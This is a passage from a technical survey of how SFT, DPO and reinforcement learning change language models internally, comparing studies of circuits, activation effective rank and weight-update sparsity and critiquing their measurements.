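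Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to sampling. Training on its own fresh answers exposes a model to more varied solutions, so, they argue, it has to use pathways that SFT left dormant. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures. Intensity and complexity peaked higher at 0.6 than at 1.0, and kurtosis fell further. Accuracy ended at 51.2% at 0.6 but stalled at about 36.5% at 1.0. They read this as evidence that internal diversity drives performance. However, temperature affects everything the model learns from, so the model that learned more could have changed more internally for that reason alone. The result also fits poorly with their explanation, because the higher temperature produced more varied samples but less internal diversity. They attribute this to noise in the training signal.

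### An even spread is not a count of mechanisms

The histogram entropy can move in the wrong direction. If 100 edges all have a strength of 1, they fall in a single bin and the entropy is zero, even though the network uses all its edges equally. If half of them drop to zero, the entropy rises to 0.69.

Kurtosis tracks how concentrated the edge strengths are, but not how the edges connect. It is 95 when one edge out of 100 is active and 45 when two are equally active, whether the second edge continues the same pathway or belongs to a separate one. Each node in this analysis is a whole attention block or MLP, so work could shift from ten heads to one within a block without changing the strength of any edge. Effective rank could also fall while the strengths stay evenly spread, since many edges can write along the same few directions.

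The choice of loss also causes a problem, because Zhang and colleagues used each model's cross-entropy on its own answer, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens it generated. The two models in a pair therefore process different text, and the gradient nearly vanishes wherever a model gives its next token a probability close to 1. In the Mistral SFT model on MATH, intensity was about 700 times lower at the shortest truncation than at the next one, probably because the first few words of its answers hardly vary. Multiplying the final logits by a constant would change these intensities without changing any circuit. Kurtosis is less sensitive, because scaling all of an answer's edges by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but it can still shift if different tokens dominate the loss. Scoring both models on the same fixed answers would remove much of this problem.

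The comparison also can't show whether post-training as a whole narrows or widens a model's circuits, because all four starting points had already been through SFT. Reinforcement learning may have undone a concentration that SFT caused, or it may have spread the computation more widely than in the base model. The evidence on DPO comes from one pair, with its own SFT data and starting weights. Attributing the difference to the algorithm would require training the same SFT checkpoint with both methods.

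### Circuits that shrink and circuits that grow

Two studies that counted attention heads, a seemingly more direct measure, disagree about SFT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and learned a mask that picks out the heads needed for chemistry answers. This circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads before training, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT compresses the computation into fewer heads, while reinforcement learning spreads it out.

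These circuits contain about half of all heads, so even unrelated circuits would share many of them. The SFT circuit kept 52% of the original heads, compared with 46% expected from a random choice of 265 heads. The reinforcement learning circuit kept 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance. This supports the paper's claim that reinforcement learning preserves more of the circuit, and it agrees with Shi and colleagues' feature comparison. But the near-chance overlap after SFT could mean either that training rebuilt the circuit or that the mask search is unstable. Running the search twice on an unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations.

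Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to trace circuits in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model during SFT on worked solutions. They report that many new attention heads entered the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and that most stayed. GRPO added only a few, which came and went as the reward fluctuated.

Part of this growth may come from tracing the two circuits on different text. Park and colleagues used the original model's own style of answer for its circuit and the opening of a reasoning trace for the trained model's. They also kept a fixed number of top-ranked edges, so a head can enter the circuit just because others dropped in rank. Switching off new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-question competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Switching off new heads in the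 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Neither study used preference data. Together they suggest that SFT changes circuits more than reinforcement learning does, but do not show whether the circuits get bigger or smaller.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Toxicity reduction is the best-studied case of DPO changing a model's internals. It isolates the preference objective well because researchers applied DPO directly to base models, without SFT first. But the preferences are narrow and artificial. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs in which the preferred text was an ordinary continuation by GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and the rejected text came from the same model steered to produce abusive text.

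An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream and $m_i$ is its activation. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose directions raise the probability of insults and obscenities. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these directions, and all the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. The neurons' activations fell instead, because small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream just enough to trigger them less often.

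This bypass explains only part of the effect. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early workshop paper, switched off the most toxic neurons and found that they accounted for 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity. The full version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), used activation patching on four base models. In each one, it set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activation after DPO and left everything else unchanged.

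| Model | Share of DPO's toxicity reduction from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 117% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% |

Most of the effect came from small changes spread over all the MLP neurons. To trace them, Yang and colleagues trained a probe with direction $w$ to detect toxic text and measured how much less each neuron wrote along it after DPO:

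$$\Delta_i=\left(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved toward it. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that moved away into four groups, by whether the neuron's direction points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last column of the table shows the effect of patching all four groups. Shares can exceed 100% because this patch leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity.

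The four groups come from sorting neurons by sign, and the experiment doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms. The change is better described as one coordinated shift spread thinly over a very large number of neurons. That counts against the idea that DPO works by deleting a circuit, at least for this behavior. Neither study measured whether the models' non-toxic answers became less varied.

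### Does alignment sit in one layer?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. The study took 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and measured how much more likely a model finds the preferred answer $y^+$ than the rejected one $y^-$:

$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

It then replaced the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time, with those of the Instruct version. Replacements in the middle layers increased the margin most. A sparse regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero, kept only layer 8 of 16. Reducing the inserted activations to four directions preserved nearly the whole effect.

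Chaudhury compares a base model with a finished Instruct model, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. The paper still presents it as a finding about preference tuning, and some of the figures label the tuned model "DPO".

The localization is also less certain than the title implies. The residual stream is a running sum, so replacing it at layer 8 brings in everything the tuned model computed up to that point. A peak there could reflect small changes in all the earlier layers, much like those Yang and colleagues found. Layer 8's coefficient is negative, so a larger difference between the two models' activations went with a smaller gain. Even if one layer did carry the effect, it would contain many heads and thousands of neurons, enough for several mechanisms.

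### The same heads, used more strongly

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested more directly whether preference training changes which components do a task. They gave models passages that contradicted facts the models had memorized, then checked which source the answer followed. They trained separate copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, SFT and DPO. Among answers that matched either the passage or the memorized fact, DPO raised the share that followed the passage from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data.

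In each copy, switching off all 336 attention heads one at a time showed which eight mattered most for handling conflicting passages. Seven of the DPO model's eight were in the starting model's top eight, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Three more DPO runs with different random seeds gave the same overlap. In larger Qwen models, the overlap was eight of eight at 3 billion parameters and seven of eight at 7 billion. A control task, recalling memorized facts, shared none of the eight heads, and switching off the heads for conflicting passages barely affected recall.

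DPO therefore changed this behavior almost completely without replacing the main heads behind it. However, the test doesn't cover mechanisms outside the top eight heads. It also switches off only one head at a time, which misses redundant heads, so DPO could delete a redundant head without the test detecting it.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed a circuit through several training stages. The study added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions that models could otherwise answer: a user's wrong guess, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or an example with the wrong label. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the cue reversed 69–92% of the resulting errors, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads already existed in the base models, and most of those models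 followed cues in plain text.

Gupta and colleagues then compared DPO checkpoints from two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with the checkpoints after the final RLVR stage. Cues had a stronger effect after RLVR in 12 of 13 tests. For one model from each family, they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the two checkpoints. This moved the effect of a user's wrong guess 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The comparison isolates RLVR, not DPO, but a similar strengthening of one circuit could narrow a model's outputs without removing other circuits.

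Post-training may also affect which circuit runs. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2. All three form a compact representation of an instruction by its last token, before they read the question. They report that the model selects different pathways in later layers only after instruction tuning. They also found that inserting the representation at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate insertions. Patching one place at a time can therefore underestimate how much a component matters.

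### Several circuits for one task

Standard methods for finding circuits can merge two circuits into one, because they average each edge's score over the whole dataset and keep the top edges. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box-recall task and got a single circuit. Of its edges, 15% belonged only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the box-recall circuit, 28% to both and 2% to neither. If tuning removed the arithmetic mechanism from such a mixture, the method would return one circuit both before and after tuning.

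To address this, they compute EAP-IG scores for each example, cluster examples with similar score patterns, and find a circuit for each cluster. Clustering separated different tasks perfectly when they were mixed, but it did less well within a task. For seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. Clustering gave circuits that clearly divided the two variants in four of these pairs, compared with two for random grouping. For pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not reliably better than random grouping.

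There may be no definite number of circuits within a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for recalling neighboring items in a list shared 60–76% of their combined edges, and the share fell steadily with distance, to 41% between the first and eighth items. One could count these as eight circuits or as one circuit that changes gradually. In their within-task experiments, Rai and colleagues had to set the number of clusters themselves because the automatic criterion split the data too finely.

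Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They conclude that no single circuit is the mechanism for a task, and that several coexist in normal operation. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each got every example right with all other edges set to zero. Repeating the search gave 20 good circuits, with less and less in common.

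Their own control suggests a more cautious reading. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though about 93% of the second circuit was still in place. A circuit that works in isolation therefore may not serve as a backup in the full model. Robustness depends on the number of circuits that can still perform the task when others fail, which may be much smaller than the number a search can find.

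Counting mechanisms before and after preference fine-tuning would require a checkpoint from each side of that stage, plus a control run trained only on the preferred answers. Researchers would run all of them on the same prompts and fixed answers, using a score such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. They would cluster the examples using attribution patterns pooled from all the checkpoints, so that each cluster means the same thing in every checkpoint. They would then find a circuit for each cluster, test it on the other clusters, and merge circuits that transfer in both directions. To detect backup circuits, they would switch circuits off singly and in combination. Repeating the procedure on an unchanged model, with new examples and random seeds, would show how much the count varies without any training. If covering a task reliably takes three circuits in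 both the SFT checkpoint and the control run, but only one in the DPO checkpoint, then comparing preferred with rejected answers during training has reduced the number of mechanisms.

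## Activation geometry: how many directions a model uses

To count the activation directions a model uses, researchers record one activation vector per text, at a chosen layer and position, and check whether the vectors differ from one another in many directions or mostly in a few. This takes only one pass over a set of texts, so they can repeat it at every checkpoint, whereas counting circuits takes many runs with different parts of the model switched off.

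### Effective rank

Suppose a researcher collects these vectors, each of length $d$, and subtracts their average. The covariance matrix of the result has $d$ eigenvalues, and each is the variance along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives that direction's share of the variance, $p_i$. Effective rank, in the version called *RankMe*, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

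$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

The formula works like the one for the effective number of next tokens. Two directions with shares of 0.5 each give an effective rank of 2. Four directions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because the first accounts for most of the variance. If those four directions had started with equal variance, the effective rank would have been 4. A sevenfold increase in variance along the first would then have lowered it to about 2.6 without any change in the other three.

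Multiplying all the vectors by a constant leaves their effective rank unchanged. Scaling the vectors just before the unembedding matrix has the same effect as scaling the logits, so outputs can collapse without any change in effective rank.

### Higher after SFT and DPO, lower after RLVR

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured RankMe in Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model made by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran SFT and DPO from the published recipe to get intermediate checkpoints. From each text, they took the last layer's activation at the last token. Their pretraining measurements used 15,000 passages of web text from FineWeb, each up to 512 tokens long, and they don't name a different source for the post-training checkpoints.

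Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. The DPO run started from the SFT checkpoint, so the second rise is attributable to the preference stage. This is some evidence against mechanistic homogenization at that stage, at least as measured by effective rank, but it comes from one recipe, with no control run trained only on the preferred answers.

Li and colleagues explain the rise by rewriting the DPO loss as

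$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the loss's $\beta$-weighted log-ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. Contrastive losses for image models have the same form. They train a network to tell a matching example from a non-matching one, and effective rank tends to rise as the network learns to make more distinctions. This is only an analogy. Contrastive image training usually compares activation vectors directly, whereas DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers.

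Effective rank fell during RLVR, and after 2,400 training steps the model did better than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but worse at pass@256 on AMC-23, a test based on the American Mathematics Competitions. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank makes it easier to search for solutions, though they call their findings primarily correlational.

The drop at pass@256 can occur without the model losing any mechanism. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%. The tenfold drop in success rate lowers the log-probability of a correct solution by only 2.3, which small shifts over hundreds of tokens could produce.

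A lower effective rank isn't necessarily a sign of damage either. Li and colleagues also followed six models through pretraining and compared effective rank with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy tended to be higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RLVR leaves the leading directions of the weight matrices almost unchanged, so a fall in activation rank doesn't have to come from the weight matrices.

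### Differences between texts and differences between answers

The rise in effective rank during SFT and DPO is compatible with the loss of output variety usually seen at these stages, because RankMe compares activations from different texts, while output variety concerns different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 100 prompts produce vectors of equal length, each perpendicular to all the others. The effective rank is then 99 (subtracting the average removes one direction), even if the model only ever gives one answer to each prompt. Tuning could make a model distinguish prompts more finely while also narrowing the range of answers it gives to each one.

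SFT can increase that certainty. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (where "rank" means the order of checkpoints by score), Aphale and Liu (2026) trained two coding models on worked solutions for different lengths of time and measured next-token entropy at the end of the prompt. Between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, this entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.399 to 0.185 in a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

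Even so, the Qwen model's pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932 at every length of training, so the model could still solve about as many problems given 64 attempts. Aphale and Liu didn't measure effective rank, and they used different models from Li and colleagues. Measuring effective rank and pass@64 on the same checkpoints would show whether the two diverge.

*Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* uses effective rank to measure another kind of spread. It computes effective rank from the activations along a model's response, so a high value means that the model's internal state varies a lot as it writes. Two studies that report "effective rank" may therefore be measuring different things.

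### Base and SFT models layer by layer

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and SFT checkpoints at every layer of Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples from each of several benchmarks, including exam questions, mathematics problems and encyclopedia articles, and averaged the activations over all tokens in each example.

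To compare the two checkpoints, they used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). This method computes how similar each pair of texts is inside each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. CKA is 1 if the sets match, even when one model's vectors are a rotated version of the other's. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. SFT therefore changed the activations most in the layers near the output, where Li and colleagues took their measurements.

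Effective rank followed almost the same curve in the base and SFT models. It was high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last fifth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell from about 0.05 to less than 0.01. (The formula can't give a value below 1, so these figures are probably fractions of some maximum.) Because the base models show the same drop, it is not evidence for Zhao and colleagues' claim that SFT overwrites older features in the last layers.

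Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during SFT, while Zhao and colleagues found hardly any difference. The two studies used different models, texts, token positions and formulas. Zhao and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average vector, so the average counts as a direction of its own. If the average accounts for 90% of the vectors' total squared length, and the other 10% is spread evenly across 100 directions, the effective rank is 100 with the average subtracted but only 2.2 without. If SFT then doubled the number of directions to 200, the effective rank without subtraction would rise only to 2.4, so a large change could be almost undetectable with Zhao and colleagues' formula.

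Studies of particular kinds of information also find little change in the later stages. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes on OLMo 2 7B to read out information the model had to track in its context. Probe accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after SFT, then barely changed during DPO and RLVR. In a separate reinforcement learning run on code, the model's own recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, but probe accuracy showed no trend. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how base and post-trained models represent emotions relative to one another, and found essentially no change in five model families. A less mature model seemed to acquire most of this structure in post-training, but that is a single case.

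### A political direction with less variance

Effective rank combines all directions into one number, so it may not show a large change along one of them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined a direction related to party politics in both Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tulu 3.1, and Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) had earlier found this direction by training a classifier on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the classifier scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

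Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings on subjects ranging from abortion to cooking a steak and measured where each fell along the direction. The standard deviation was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the Instruct model, so the variance fell elevenfold. The range shrank from 1.75 to 0.40. The outputs changed similarly. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model called the foundation a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

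The tuned model still represents the difference between the parties, since the classifier learned it from that model's activations. It is less certain that the base model represents it in the same way, because Tam trained no classifier on the base model and warns against reading that model's scores as partisan. Tam introduces the subject through RLHF but notes that Llama 3.1's post-training used repeated rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The result therefore covers all of post-training, not just the preference stage.

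Tam also used a sparse autoencoder that allows 64 active features per prompt. Across all the prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the Instruct model used 244. The Instruct model may draw on fewer features in these contexts, but the chat template could explain part of the drop. If the Instruct activations came from a template token at the end of each prompt, they would be more alike because that token was the same every time.

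In the Instruct model, the political direction is still connected to the output, though changing the output may take a stronger push. *The Amplifying Mirror* found that pushing the model along the whole direction reversed its stances. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection, because adding the direction of a single political feature to the activations made the base model's text more partisan but left the Instruct model's text balanced. However, even the strongest of these additions moved the partisan score by only 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction at the same setting.

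Effective rank can rise when variance along one direction falls. In the earlier example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an elevenfold reduction along the first direction would raise the effective rank from 2.6 to 3.9, because the variance would be spread more evenly. Tam's result is therefore compatible with the rise that Li and colleagues found during SFT and DPO, even though both studies started from the same base model.

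### Why circuit measures point the other way

Li and colleagues found that RLVR reduced the spread of activations and DPO increased it. Both results seem to contradict the circuit study by Zhang and colleagues, in which online reinforcement learning usually spread strength more evenly across a model's connections, while DPO had weaker and mixed effects.

Both can be right because a connection's strength and the direction it writes to are separate properties. Suppose only one attention head contributes before training, and it writes to one of four perpendicular directions, depending on the prompt. If the four are equally common, the effective rank is 3 after subtracting the average. After training, four heads contribute equally, but all write along the same direction, with a strength that varies between prompts. The contributions are now spread more evenly across connections, yet the effective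 rank has fallen to 1. The reverse change would raise the effective rank and concentrate the contributions in one head.

Zhang and colleagues reported one measure closer to effective rank, the correlation between patterns of connection strengths from different answers. The patterns became less alike after online reinforcement learning and, to a lesser extent, after DPO. On this measure, the two studies' results are consistent for DPO, which makes a model respond more differently to different inputs, and conflict only for reinforcement learning.

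Different inputs could explain that conflict. Zhang and colleagues analyzed only answers to mathematics problems. If Li and colleagues used web text throughout, they tested the model on text unlike the tasks that RLVR had rewarded. Training might make activations on ordinary prose more alike while spreading the computation for mathematics problems over more connections.

The starting models differed too. Zhang and colleagues began reinforcement learning right after SFT, whereas RLVR in Tulu 3.1 began after a DPO stage that had just raised the effective rank, and RLVR may have partly reversed that rise. Zhang and colleagues' two DPO runs also trained for mathematics, while Tulu's trained a general assistant. Applying both measures to the same fixed answers at every Tulu checkpoint would show which of these differences matter.

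### Directions are not mechanisms

Even if the two measures agreed, neither would give the number of mechanisms, because a single mechanism can use many directions. For example, a mechanism could represent the time of year as an angle $\theta$ and write $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ to separate directions for every $k$ from 1 to 50. If all values of $\theta$ were equally common, the effective rank would be 100, although $\theta$ alone determines the entire vector. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) predicts a similar gap in real models, with effective rank far above the number of quantities that vary independently.

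Several mechanisms can also share one direction. If the two redundant circuits in the earlier example write along the same direction, deleting one leaves the final activations and their effective rank unchanged. The deletion would change connection strengths, but they don't distinguish one circuit from two either.

A mechanism can have its own direction but account for too little variance to change effective rank much. If the effective rank is 100 and training removes a direction with 0.1% of the variance, the effective rank falls only to 99.7. Together, such small directions can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the pretrained OLMo 2 7B model, its accuracy on SciQ went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

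## Weight comparisons: how much of the network changes

Comparisons of features, circuits or activation directions depend on the choice of prompts, because activations vary with the input. Weights are the same for every prompt, so a researcher can subtract each weight's value before a training stage from its value afterwards and study the differences without running the model. If the checkpoints come from just before and just after preference fine-tuning, the differences show how that stage changed the network. Researchers still need a control run to tell whether a change came from training on comparisons between answers or from further training in general.

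### Most weights appear unchanged

*Update sparsity* is the share of a model's $n$ weights that a training stage leaves the same within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{i:\left|\theta_i^{\text{after}}-\theta_i^{\text{before}}\right|\le\tau\right\}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of parameters that change during fine-tuning, counting differences within 0.00001 as no change. The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO as well as PPO and GRPO. It reports that such training changed only 5–30% of the parameters across ten models. SFT changed 85–94%. In Tulu 3 8B, whose training pipeline includes both stages, SFT left 6.8% of the weights unchanged and DPO left 81.4% unchanged.

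Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the layer normalization weights, which hardly changed. This even spread fits the toxicity experiments, in which DPO worked through small shifts across all the MLP neurons.

### What rounding hides

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. An update has to move the weight by more than half that gap, about 0.00006, or the weight rounds back to its old value.

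Single training steps are far smaller. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, and the learning rate in Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO run peaked at 0.0000005. At that rate, a weight near 0.02 would need at least 120 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

Whether small steps add up depends on how the training software stores the weights. Many pipelines keep a master copy in float32, where small steps accumulate, and round it to the less precise bfloat16 only for computation. Without a master copy, rounding erases each small step separately. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to a float32 master copy can change every weight, while rounding suppresses many of the updates made directly in bfloat16. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without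 an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites full fine-tuning of small language models in which 77–98% of the weights stored in bfloat16 never changed.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured weight changes during GRPO training of five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step. The learning rate had the most influence on how many weights stayed the same. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite an experiment in which training entirely in float32 eliminated the update sparsity.

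This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation that about 70% of the parameters in one model were untouched throughout training. They inferred this from stored checkpoints, but the updates to those weights may well have been too small to change their stored values.

*The Path Not Taken* objects that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Its training software accumulates updates in float32, so a weight that ends with its old bfloat16 value must have moved very little overall. The paper tested for exact equality and found 36–92% of weights unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Rounding affects both kinds of training, so SFT must have moved the weights further. A higher learning rate could explain much of that difference. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times higher.

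The tolerance matters too. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so Mukherjee and colleagues' main test can count a real change as no change. Their appendix repeats the measurement with a tolerance a thousand times smaller:

| Tuned model | Method | Unchanged, main tolerance | Unchanged, stricter tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
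| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B (ORPO alpha) | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

Training changed between 12% and 50% of the weights in these models under the stricter count. The two DPO results stayed fairly close to the headline range, but the PPO and SimPO updates were much less sparse.

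Updates can also be sparse when training doesn't compare answers. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on correct answers it had generated itself, 91% of its weights stayed the same. They conclude that updates are sparse mainly because the training text resembles what the model already writes. This is plausible, since a model needs to change little to fit such text, but their examples come from different training recipes, so the effect of the text can't be separated from that of the learning rate.

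### Whether the same weights change each time

If preference training acted on a particular mechanism, separate runs should change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint with different random seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

The chance figure assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding makes that false, because a small weight needs a smaller update to reach its next bfloat16 value. *The Path Not Taken* found that visible changes fall on small weights more often than expected by chance. Two runs could therefore overlap somewhat more than the chance figure even if their updates were in unrelated directions.

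Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights is enough. They ran DPO normally, noted which weights had changed, then trained again from the same checkpoint with all the others frozen. The second model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% for the first, and 94.0% of the two models' weights matched within the usual tolerance.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the frozen weights match automatically. If the run was as sparse as the released Tulu 3 8B model, 81% of the weights were frozen, and only about two-thirds of the rest ended at the same values. All the weights agreed within 0.0001, but a weight needs at least 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far, so the starting checkpoint might have come close to passing the same test.

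To investigate why separate training runs change many of the same weights, *The Path Not Taken* rewrote two layers of a model without changing what they compute. It rotated the matrices that carry information through the attention heads and, in one of the layers, also reordered the heads. After training, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. The paper concludes that the structure of the pretrained weights determines which weights training changes.

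But reordering the heads also moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if training had changed exactly the same heads in both runs. A list of changed positions is a poor guide to the mechanisms involved because it depends on how computation is laid out in the network.

### Which directions change

A matrix's *singular value decomposition* is a better description, because it treats the matrix as a whole:

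$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a route through the layer. It takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result in the direction $u_i$. The principal routes are those with the largest singular values.

*The Path Not Taken* argues that RLVR avoids changing the weights along their principal directions. It proposes that each training step can change the model's answers only slightly, which limits how much the weights change. The pretrained weights then steer the change away from the principal directions, where it would disturb the output most, and bfloat16 precision hides the smallest changes. The paper found that RLVR rotated the principal directions much less than SFT did. It also compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with versions tuned further by DPO and SimPO, which isolates the effect of preference tuning, and again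 found only slight rotation.

Some of this follows from the size of the update alone. A theorem in the paper bounds the angle $\theta$ by which the first $k$ directions can rotate:

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|$ is the largest singular value of the update. If it is small compared with the gap between the weight matrix's leading singular values and the rest, the leading directions can't rotate far, whatever the training objective. To show that RLVR or DPO avoids those directions, one would need to compare its update with an SFT update of the same size.

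In a more direct experiment from the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with RLVR while half of its weights were frozen. The model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics tests when only the half most involved in the principal routes was trained, 55.4% when only the other half was trained, and 57.4% with ordinary training. This supports the steering account, but the difference between the halves is small.

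### Full rank, but few strong directions

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the updates were sparse but reached 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every independent direction, however small. Rounding can raise it close to the maximum even for a simple update, because each entry gets a slightly different rounding error.

*Stable rank* counts only strong directions. It is the sum of an update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so ten equally strong directions give 10. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured it in two of the same models. GRPO's update to DeepSeek-Math had 99.4% of full rank but a stable rank of 18. The update to Eurus 2 from PRIME, an online method, had 99.5% of full rank and a stable rank of 11. Three DPO updates had stable ranks of 20 to 27, in matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

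One direction of each weight update may be enough for reasoning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest direction and enlarged it to the size of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), models rebuilt this way reason almost as well as fully trained ones. But the enlargement is considerable, multiplying the direction by the square root of the stable rank, or about 4.5 when the stable rank is 20. The experiments measured reasoning scores, not the variety of answers.

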